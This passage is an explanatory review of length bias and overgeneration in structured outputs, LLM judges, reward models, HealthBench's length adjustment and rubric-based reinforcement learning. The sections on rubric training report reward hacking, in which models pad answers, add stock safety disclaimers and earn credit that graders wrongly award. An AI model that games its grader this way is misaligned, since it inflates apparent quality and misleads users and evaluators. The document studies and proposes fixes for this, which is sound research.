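The simplest change is to delete fields that nobody will use. Very long forms may also fail outright. In *ExtractBench* (2026), models produced no valid records for a 369-field schema for company filings, with or without the providers' structured-output modes enforcing it.

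A field should be optional or accept an escape value if some documents lack the information to fill it, but some software restricts optional fields. When OpenAI launched its strict output mode in 2024, the developer Simon Willison noted that every field had to be listed as required. The documentation quoted in the forum thread *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs* gives the workaround of letting the field accept null. The field must still appear in the record, but the model does not have to invent a value for it.

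Escape values such as "not_documented" need a precise definition. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) tested two models on filling in seventeen fields from hospital discharge notes with "yes", "no" or "not_documented". Three wordings of the same prompt often produced different entries, but most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not_documented". The models were fairly consistent about whether a finding was present, but much less consistent about whether a note ruled it out or never mentioned it. Using one value for both is safer if nobody will act on the distinction.

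Placeholder values are a poor substitute for leaving a field empty. *SO-Bench* (2025) tests how well models extract data from images. If a model cannot read the value for a required field with a fixed list of options, the prompt tells it to enter the schema's default or, if there is none, a fixed value or the first permitted one. This keeps the record valid, but a later user cannot tell the placeholder from a real entry.

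For lists, designers should usually leave out minimum counts. If a minimum is necessary, telling the model that fewer items are acceptable reduces padding, but in Barali and Paudel's tests it also raised the share of missed items from 17.0% to 24.3%. A stated maximum suits tasks where the useful list is short and the model usually produces a long one. In the same tests, asking for "up to" a given number of items produced the best F1 (0.60, against 0.53 with no count), although it made some short lists too long.

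The software around the form can also cause padding. Many programs return an invalid record to the model with the error message and ask for another attempt. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists that fell short of the minimum, the share of lists that contained more items than the true count rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3. A program can avoid prompting the model to pad a truthful answer by accepting the short list or passing it to a person.

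## How graders treat longer answers and extra items

Graders can encourage over-generation by favouring long answers. Longer answers often deserve higher scores, though, because they contain more of what the reader needs, so researchers testing a grader for length bias have to change an answer's length without changing its quality.

### Padding and truncation pairs

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five language-model judges on two sets of answer pairs. For the padding pairs, a model wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions, then expanded it without adding new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. A fair judge should call these pairs a tie or slightly prefer the short version. For the truncation pairs, Soumik cut each of 25 thorough answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of its length. A fair judge should choose the longer answer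 in these pairs because it is more complete.

A judge's bias shows only when its results on both sets are read together.

| What the judge responds to | Choice in padding pairs | Choice in truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer answer | Complete answer |
| Brevity | Shorter answer | Truncated answer |
| Content | Tie or shorter answer | Complete answer |

The padding score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Soumik repeated the test with two more elaborate prompts, one of which told the judge to reason step by step. For the other, Soumik added a rubric and ran every comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time.

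| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, reasoning | Padding score, reasoning and rubric | Complete answer chosen, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

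With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred longer answers even when the extra words were filler. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer. But Claude chose the complete answer in every truncation pair, so it was not just picking the shorter text.

With 50 padding pairs, chance could move a score by up to about 0.27 in either direction. The preference for length is therefore clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro and less certain for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference. Sixteen of the 50 "expansions" were shorter than the originals. Soumik scored these by actual length, so the original counted as the longer answer in those pairs. The judges date from 2025 or earlier.

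The elaborate prompts did not remove the length bias. GPT-4o went from neutral to preferring longer answers, and Claude's score changed sign. The rubric may have contributed, because two of its five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning) favour saying more and none rewards brevity. However, step-by-step reasoning without the rubric produced most of the rise. The combined prompt also made most of the judges agree with people more often. On 400 comparisons that people had already judged, Claude's agreement with them rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. A prompt can therefore increase a judge's agreement with people and still make it more lenient towards padding, perhaps because people also somewhat prefer longer answers.

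Formatting affected four of the five judges more than length did. Soumik gave the judges the same content once as plain prose and once with headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale, the preference for the formatted version ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who reviewed 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so the 57% figure is rough.

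A longer checklist usually also has more headings and bullet points. If a judge prefers it in an ordinary comparison, the preference could come from its length or its formatting.

### Reward models that penalise length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, the scoring models used in training, on school mathematics problems, where an answer can become much longer and stay correct. For each problem they collected a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words), and a wordy rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). They counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

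| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Concise, length signal removed | Verbose, length signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

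DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long. It scored 83.7% on the verbose answers because the correct answer was also the longer one. The four newer models favored shorter answers instead. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one in 44% of cases. Developers had trained these newer models on data selected to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

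The last two columns show what happened when the researchers removed the length signal from inside each reward model. Before it outputs a score, a reward model turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over verbose correct answers, did the same for concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p along which h changes as answers get wordier. They then subtracted the part of h that lies along p:

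h_new = h − (p · h) p

The reward model computes its score from h_new as usual. Nobody has to retrain it.

The correction closed most of the gap between concise and verbose answers for three of the four newer models. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa fell to just below chance on verbose answers, as it should for a model that had been scoring length rather than mathematics. Clumsy rewriting could explain part of the newer models' original drop in accuracy, since a small language model wrote the verbose versions. But removing a single direction restored much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that length, or something closely tied to it, caused much of the drop.

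Checking only the correlation between reward and length would have been simpler but misleading, because longer answers in a general collection may simply be better on average. On RewardBench 2, a general test set for reward models, all five models tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61, although four of them had marked down long answers in mathematics. Removing the length signal cut DeBERTa's correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 and left those of the newer models about the same or slightly higher. Average accuracy on the test set fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

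Fein and colleagues also tried the correction in best-of-N selection, where a model writes many answers and the reward model picks one. With 64 candidates for each mathematics problem, the correction raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%. For general requests, they built new directions from such requests, and the length-controlled win rate of the chosen answers improved for four of the five reward models.

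Dubois and colleagues introduced that measure in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. They left the judge's verdicts unchanged and fitted a regression to them to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

### The HealthBench length adjustment

Some benchmarks now explicitly subtract points for length. HealthBench, which OpenAI uses to test answers to health questions, grades each answer against a rubric. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), a report on the model's safety tests, gives two reasons for adjusting scores for length. A long answer has more chances to meet criteria that award points, and a developer could use this to raise a score without making the answers more useful or safer.

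To set the size of the penalty, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated a straight-line relation between length and score. Answers of 2,000 characters keep their score. Longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them:

adjusted score = score − s × (length − 2,000) / 500

The slope s is the number of points, on a scale of 0 to 100, that scores rise per 500 additional characters. It is 2.99 for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard (a harder subset), 1.47 for HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. The slope for Consensus is probably low because models already score about 95 on it, so longer answers have little room to raise the score.

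OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) keep the same slopes and 2,000-character mark. Both add that the prompts do not mention the penalty. The table gives the HealthBench scores of five models from the three cards.

| Model | Mean length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | −5.4 | 57.7 |
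| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | −13.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | −1.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | +1.4 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | +1.4 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 leads GPT-5 by 1.1 points before the length adjustment and trails it by 6.8 afterwards. Its answers are 2,222 characters over the mark, so the adjustment subtracts 2.99 × 2,222/500 = 13.3 points. GPT-5's answers are 904 over and lose 5.4 points. Any slope above about 0.42 points per 500 characters would reverse the ranking, because GPT-5.1 wrote 1,318 more characters than GPT-5 for its 1.1 extra points. OpenAI's slope of 2.99 is about seven times that threshold.

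GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 also change places after the adjustment for length, but the evidence for this switch is much weaker. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 leads by 2.8 points with answers 549 characters longer. The two would tie at a slope of 2.55 points per 500 characters, which is 15% below OpenAI's estimate.

The adjustment also changes the longer-term trend. GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score is 6.2 points lower than that of GPT-5, which was released more than a year earlier, but its adjusted score is slightly higher.

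For the September card, OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress, because it believes the original benchmark is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. Answers on HealthBench Professional are longer, and the slope is lower. GPT-6 Astra's answers average 3,185 characters, and its score drops from 68.2 to 64.7, still the highest in the card.

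### Whether the penalty also charges for useful content

The formula counts characters, so a warning about a dangerous drug interaction gets the same deduction as an equally long closing offer of further help. OpenAI's method for estimating the slope does not separate the two either. When a model writes more at a higher verbosity setting, some of the points it gains come from information that a patient or doctor would want, but the adjustment deducts the average gain whatever its source.

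Under HealthBench's length penalty, another 500 characters raise the final score only if they add more than 2.99 points to the rubric score. Content of that length that earns five points raises the final score by about two, while filler lowers it by about three. Longer answers can still score higher. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 wrote about 500 characters more than GPT-5.4 and lost an extra 1.5 points for length, but it finished 3.7 points ahead because its unadjusted score was 5.3 points higher.

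*MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of several models that cooperate to answer medical questions, supports the objection with data from 525 of the system's answers to HealthBench Professional. Answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47 out of 1, because they left out items listed in the rubrics. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. These averages compare answers to different questions, though, and some questions may both need a longer answer and have easier criteria.

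The system's developers responded by instructing it to cut wording but never content. The instruction listed what to remove, such as transitions and introductory sentences, and what to keep, such as drug doses, time limits and warning signs. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score improved. At OpenAI's length-penalty rate, the shorter answers would gain about 4.7 points from the lower penalty alone, so a higher adjusted score does not show that the content got better, though it suggests that much of the original text could be removed with little loss.

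Choosing a slope is harder for teams that use other models and graders. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes further training for medical models and measures the result on HealthBench. For one model, Apertus-70B, the average answer grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters and the score rose by 10.0 points, or 4.6 after a length adjustment. The paper applies a slope of 1.47 to the full HealthBench set, but OpenAI uses that slope for HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's slope for the full set is 2.99, which would subtract 10.8 points and eliminate the gain.

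The 2.99 figure may not be right here, because OpenAI estimated it on its own models, while these answers came from Apertus and a Gemma model graded them. To get a reliable adjustment, a team would have to run its own models at several answer lengths and use its own grader.

Adjusting for length can change how a new model ranks against its rivals. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies OpenAI's slopes to a medical model whose answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The adjusted scores and these lengths imply that KMed-31B scored nearly 42 before adjustment, about three points above both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. After adjustment it scores 25.3, behind Claude Opus 5 at 32.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.2. OpenAI reports only 33.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark, so scores from different teams are not comparable even when the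 slopes are identical.

The 2,000-character mark matters less than the slope, because moving it changes every model's score by the same number of points and leaves their order unchanged. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets the mark at the median length of ten models' answers at each task level, which is 1,151 characters for standardized clinical scenarios. Using the median makes an adjusted score easier to read, since an answer of typical length keeps its score.

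Taken literally, OpenAI's formula for rewarding short answers gives an empty answer 12 points on HealthBench and nearly 16 on HealthBench Hard. The clinical benchmark limits this weakness by keeping any answer with a safety-critical error at zero, however short it is.

A per-character penalty at the HealthBench slope also does little to stop a model from listing unneeded items, although it discourages padding text. Adding "Emergency contact" to the loan form takes 17 characters and would lower the score by 0.1 points, while a 120-character sentence explaining why the field matters would lower it by 0.7. A 50-character checklist line would lower it by 0.3, so if a line that meets a criterion earns five points, adding a doubtful line raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 6% chance of meeting one.

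### How scoring rules treat an extra field

A grader can count extra items directly in structured outputs, but common scoring rules differ in how much they penalize them. Suppose the equipment-loan office wants a record with the manager's five fields, and a grader compares a model's record with the correct one. The grader might require the two records to be identical, count how many of the five expected fields are right, or calculate F1 from coverage and precision.

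| Model's record | Identical to the correct record? | Expected fields correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct fields | Yes | 100% | 1.00 |
| Five correct fields and one extra | No | 100% | 0.91 |
| Five correct fields and nine extra | No | 100% | 0.53 |
| Four correct fields, one missing | No | 80% | 0.89 |

The identical-record rule penalizes one extra field as much as nine, and as much as a missing due date. A grader that checks only the expected fields ignores extras, so the fourteen-field record gets a perfect score. Of the three methods, only F1 gets worse as extras accumulate, although one extra field and one missing field lower it by almost the same amount.

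The studies described earlier also differ in how they score extra items. Barali and Paudel failed any list that was too long, and Qian counted extra entries against precision, while extras don't affect the share of expected fields in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. A model that fills in everything can therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on another.

A record can pass schema validation and still contain fields the task did not need. JSON Schema accepts fields that the schema doesn't define unless the designer forbids them with the setting "additionalProperties": false. Even with that setting, unneeded optional fields are valid.

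Extra arguments in function calls are also difficult to grade because they may change nothing. If a calendar service sends reminders by default, a call that explicitly turns them on has the same effect as one that omits the argument. A grader that compares the text of the two calls would mark the first as wrong. A grader that runs both and compares the resulting calendar entries would accept it, and would still catch an extra argument that invited the wrong people.

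A grader also needs a rule for fields that a model has filled with null. If the grader counts fields, it penalizes a null emergency contact as much as an invented name and number. If it counts only the values entered, as the *MUC-7 Test Scores* guide does, it marks only the invented contact as an error.

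## Training experiments that reward coverage, and the effect of adding precision

A grader that favours extra content makes a benchmark less reliable, but in training its scores also change how the model writes. Rubric-based training usually rewards weighted coverage, with the grader deciding which criteria an answer meets. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) name "verbosity exploitation" as one failure of such training, in which the model writes long answers with little substance to seem complete. They add that, according to technical reports, developers of production models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use rubric-like criteria in training.

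The experiments below all train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers and the grader scores them. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less so. If an answer meets just one more criterion than the other 15 because it is longer, training reinforces its length too.

All of these experiments trained open Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models, and mostly used language models as judges.

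### What the rubrics reward

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the available points and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. An answer that met every presence-based criterion and broke every absence-based one would still score at least 0.90.

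The classification may slightly exaggerate the imbalance because it treats style criteria as presence-based. One of the paper's examples is a criterion for jargon-free language, which partly means leaving words out. But style criteria make up only 11.3% of the weight, so presence-based criteria would still dominate without them.

Some rubrics also reward content that the user does not need. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, an injury in young children. One sentence could answer the question. The rubric's 16 criteria include a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", and at least two uses of each of two names for the injury. Two other criteria require a brief answer that keeps to the age range. A model can earn most of the points by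 writing a short essay, even if the grader applies the rubric perfectly.

### Errors by the grader

Reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without improving its answers, can happen for two reasons. The grader may mark criteria as met when they are not, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues separate these two causes in a paper published in May 2026.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. They trained on each set twice, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed with it on 92.1% of both.

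Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to accept and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, nearly two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that the panel thought the answer had not met. In larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

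A language model sorted the 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by type of error. In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a multi-part requirement. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different claim. A grader that makes such errors rewards a model for touching on many topics without dealing with any of them properly.

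Answers grew longer with both graders, but more with the weak one. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. Science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long, respectively.

Some of the strong grader's apparent errors may be the panel's, because the panel's members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did on a separate set of expert-marked answers. The weak grader agreed with the experts less often. The main result is also supported by HealthBench, which scores answers using physicians' rubrics. The medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader reached 0.316.

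### Gaps in the rubric

For the second cause, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the strong grader. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on the medical test prompts and on HealthBench, which was not part of the training.

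| Quality | Medical test, original | Medical test, trained | HealthBench, original | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |
| Mean length in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 | 2,067 | 3,444 |

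The judges rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. Their instructions may have widened the gap. They had to rate conciseness before giving an overall score, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A patient who wanted every possible treatment mentioned might judge differently.

The effect is weaker on HealthBench, where the model's answers grew less and judges without a rubric marked them down less. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the model never trained on those rubrics and these judges didn't use them, so the rubrics cannot explain either difference, and the questions themselves are a more likely reason.

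The criteria that improved most in training were among the easiest to meet by adding text.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by original | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
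| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaves out something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Safety disclaimers rose by 34.9 points, probably because a model can add the same advice to see a doctor to almost any answer. The model also became more likely to include things it should have left out, but this barely reduced its reward. Weighted by their share of the rubric, presence-based criteria added about 13 points to the reward, and absence-based criteria subtracted less than 0.2.

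During training, answers to the same prompt met more presence-based criteria as they got longer (a correlation of 0.53). Absence-based criteria showed no such relation. Longer answers also contained more false claims, though the share of claims that were false did not rise with the presence-based score. Longer answers may therefore have had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

The model also had to answer without seeing the rubrics. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical criteria in the original model's prompt, its panel-checked reward was 0.75, compared with 0.25 without them. Training with the weak grader raised the reward without the criteria to only about 0.38. The untrained model could evidently write most of the wanted content when given the criteria, but could not reliably identify that content without them. A coverage-only reward favours long answers most in this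 situation.

All this evidence about the rubrics is correlational because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on more balanced rubrics. They also trained each model only once per setting.

### How FORK adds precision

An October 2026 paper tests the explanation more directly by changing the reward. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe a method called FORK, which scores each answer in six steps:

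1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence. It discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets. Their weighted share is the coverage, as in the standard reward.
3. For each criterion that the answer meets, the grader lists every unit that supplies part of what the criterion asks for.
4. Each criterion has one credit, which its matching units share equally. A unit that matches several criteria adds up its shares.
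5. The grader reads the answer with these totals and chooses a threshold. Units at or above it count as necessary, unless they repeat an earlier necessary unit.
6. The grader checks the facts in each unit separately.

Precision is the share of all units that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the F-beta score of precision and coverage.

Suppose a borrower asks the equipment-loan office how to return a projector. The rubric has three equally weighted criteria: when to return it, what to bring and where to take it.

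| Unit | Criterion | Credit | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the projector by the date due. | When | 1/3 | Yes |
| Make sure that it is back on time. | When | 1/3 | No, a repeat |
| Bring the power cable too. | What | 1 | Yes |
| Take everything to the lending desk. | Where | 1 | Yes |
| Projectors are useful in meetings. | None | 0 | No |
| In short, do not return it late. | When | 1/3 | No, a repeat |

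The answer covers all three criteria, so the standard reward is 1. With a threshold of 0.30 and the repeats removed, three of the six units are necessary. If all are correct, precision is 0.5 and the F1 reward is 0.67. An answer with only the three necessary sentences would score 1 under both rewards, but only FORK would score it higher than the original answer.

All three sentences about the date receive the same share of the credit, so dividing the credit does not by itself identify the repeats. At a threshold of 0.30 all three would count as necessary, and at 0.50 none would, even though the borrower needs to know the date. The grader's prompt solves this with an instruction to remove later repeats, but the paper's formula for necessity does not include that instruction.

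The scoring has some gaps. Greetings and headings do not lower precision, because the first step discards them. The credits also do not reflect the criteria's weights, so a sentence that serves a minor criterion counts as much towards precision as a sentence that serves a vital one.

A more serious limitation is that a unit cannot count as necessary unless it matches a criterion, however useful it is. The accessories field in the second draft of the loan form would fail for this reason.

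### Results with FORK

Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical prompts, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the grader. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Mean length | Win rate | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
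| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Coverage, with absence-based criteria weighted more | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

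Rewarding coverage nearly quadrupled the length of answers and almost halved their precision. In one answer about coughing, the model repeatedly ended with "Stay well!" and then began answering again.

FORK's answers were 2.6 times shorter than those from the coverage reward, and their coverage was 3.2 points lower. With β = 1.25, which favours coverage slightly more, they were 2.1 times shorter and coverage was 35.8%, nearly the same as with the coverage reward. According to the paper's abstract, FORK raised the win rate from 10.6% to 68.0% on the medical test and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. The lower figures are for OnlineRubrics, and the plain coverage reward did even worse.

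The harm done by a coverage reward seems to vary a good deal from run to run. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model on the same medical prompts with a different grader, and its answers averaged 5,778 characters rather than 9,195. The comparison with the original model is therefore more informative. FORK's answers were still 45% longer than the original's and were rated less concise (4.49 against 5.58 out of 7). They won because the judge rated them more complete (5.73 against 4.83), safer and about as accurate, so some of the added length was evidently useful.

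### Alternatives to FORK

Telling the grader to look for excess had little effect. For one baseline, Ryu and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring that every part of the answer be needed and the other that every claim be correct. Answers became only 8% shorter. Medical rubrics in this collection average about thirty criteria, so two more have little influence on the total score. The added criteria are also all-or-nothing, so a single unneeded sentence fails the first criterion, and another twenty don't lower the score further.

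Giving absence-based criteria more weight hardly changed the length either. These criteria usually forbid something specific, such as inventing eligibility rules, so a rambling answer can meet all of them. OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training by comparing the current model's answers with the original model's. It achieved the highest coverage in the table, but its answers were nearly as long as those from the plain coverage reward.

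*MetaRubric*, another method from October 2026, rates conciseness separately from the criteria. Its prompt tells the grader not to reward verbosity. The grader scores each criterion, then rates the conciseness of the whole answer and checks whether evidence supports its claims, including claims that no criterion covers.

In the strongest alternative to FORK that Ryu and colleagues tested, the grader compared each new answer with the original model's and rewarded the one it preferred overall, considering coverage, correctness and necessity. Its win rates were within three points of FORK's, but it had an advantage on that measure because it trained the model on nearly the same comparison that the final judge made. Its coverage was five points lower than FORK's on the medical test and 2.4 points lower on HealthBench. With a different judging prompt, its win rate was 89.4% on HealthBench, compared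 with 88.6% for FORK (β = 1), and 80.8% on the medical test, compared with 84.8%. The choice therefore depends on how much coverage matters.

Ryu and colleagues also tried FORK with a simpler measure of precision, in which the grader read each unit and judged directly whether a concise answer would need it. The win rate on the medical test was 44.0%, far above that of any coverage-based reward but below the 68.0% for the credit method. To compare the two ways of judging necessity, the researchers deleted the units that each method marked as unnecessary from 40 answers. They could delete 40% of all units with almost no loss of coverage using the credit method, whereas coverage fell steadily with direct judgements. This test favours the credit method, though, because it measures the loss only against the rubric that the credits come from.

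### Choosing how to combine the two

The way in which the reward combines precision and coverage also affects the result.

| Combination | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2% | 55.3% |
| F1 | 32.5% | 53.2% |
| F1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| F2 | 35.5% | 43.6% |

A simple average of precision and coverage weights the two equally, so a model can make up for missing content by writing a few safe sentences. F1 gives more credit for improving whichever is lower. At a precision of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.3, a small gain in coverage raises F1 about 2.8 times as much as an equal gain in precision. F2 gives coverage more weight than F1.25 does, but training with F2 did not produce higher coverage, so tolerating more unneeded units brought no benefit here.

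The effect was similar but smaller on science questions. With β = 1.25, FORK won 61.5% of comparisons with the original model, and the model trained with the coverage reward won 38.6%. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions held out of training, FORK's win rate was 67.1% against 16.1%, but its shorter answers left out some wanted content, with coverage of 58.9% against 64.4%.

All these figures depend on graders that are only moderately good at recognising excess. Ryu and colleagues compared their training grader with the majority view of three leading models. The grader's direct judgements of necessity had a correlation of 0.53 with the majority view, while its choices of threshold, which FORK uses, had a correlation of 0.76. The comparison covered only 40 answers and included no human graders.

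### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, removes a random share of the criteria, such as 30% or 50%, at each training step. It calculates the usual coverage reward from the remaining criteria and does not measure precision. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores are comparable. The method is meant to stop a model from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to seem well organised, since that criterion often does not count.

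The change does not make short answers more attractive on average. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and δₖ the difference between an answer's result on that criterion and the group's average. The answer's lead over the group is then the sum of wₖδₖ. If each criterion drops out with probability f, then

average lead = (1 − f) × Σ wₖδₖ

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ²

The factor 1 − f shrinks every answer's lead by the same proportion, and GRPO removes it when it standardises the scores. Dropout's remaining effect is noise, which is greatest when an answer's lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Tricks that satisfy one criterion therefore give a less steady training signal than broad improvements do. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

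They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to separate questions, from HealthBench Hard for the medical models and ResearchQA for the science models. The table gives these scores, with the last three columns averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | Best score, no dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, 30% dropout | Late score, 50% dropout |
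|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in all but one of the twelve comparisons. It reduced the damage from long training but did not prevent it. In every row, the best score without dropout is higher than any late score with it, so a developer would do better to stop training at the right moment. But to find that moment, the developer would need a judge like the stronger one, which costs about twenty times as much to run. Nearly all the results come from single training runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

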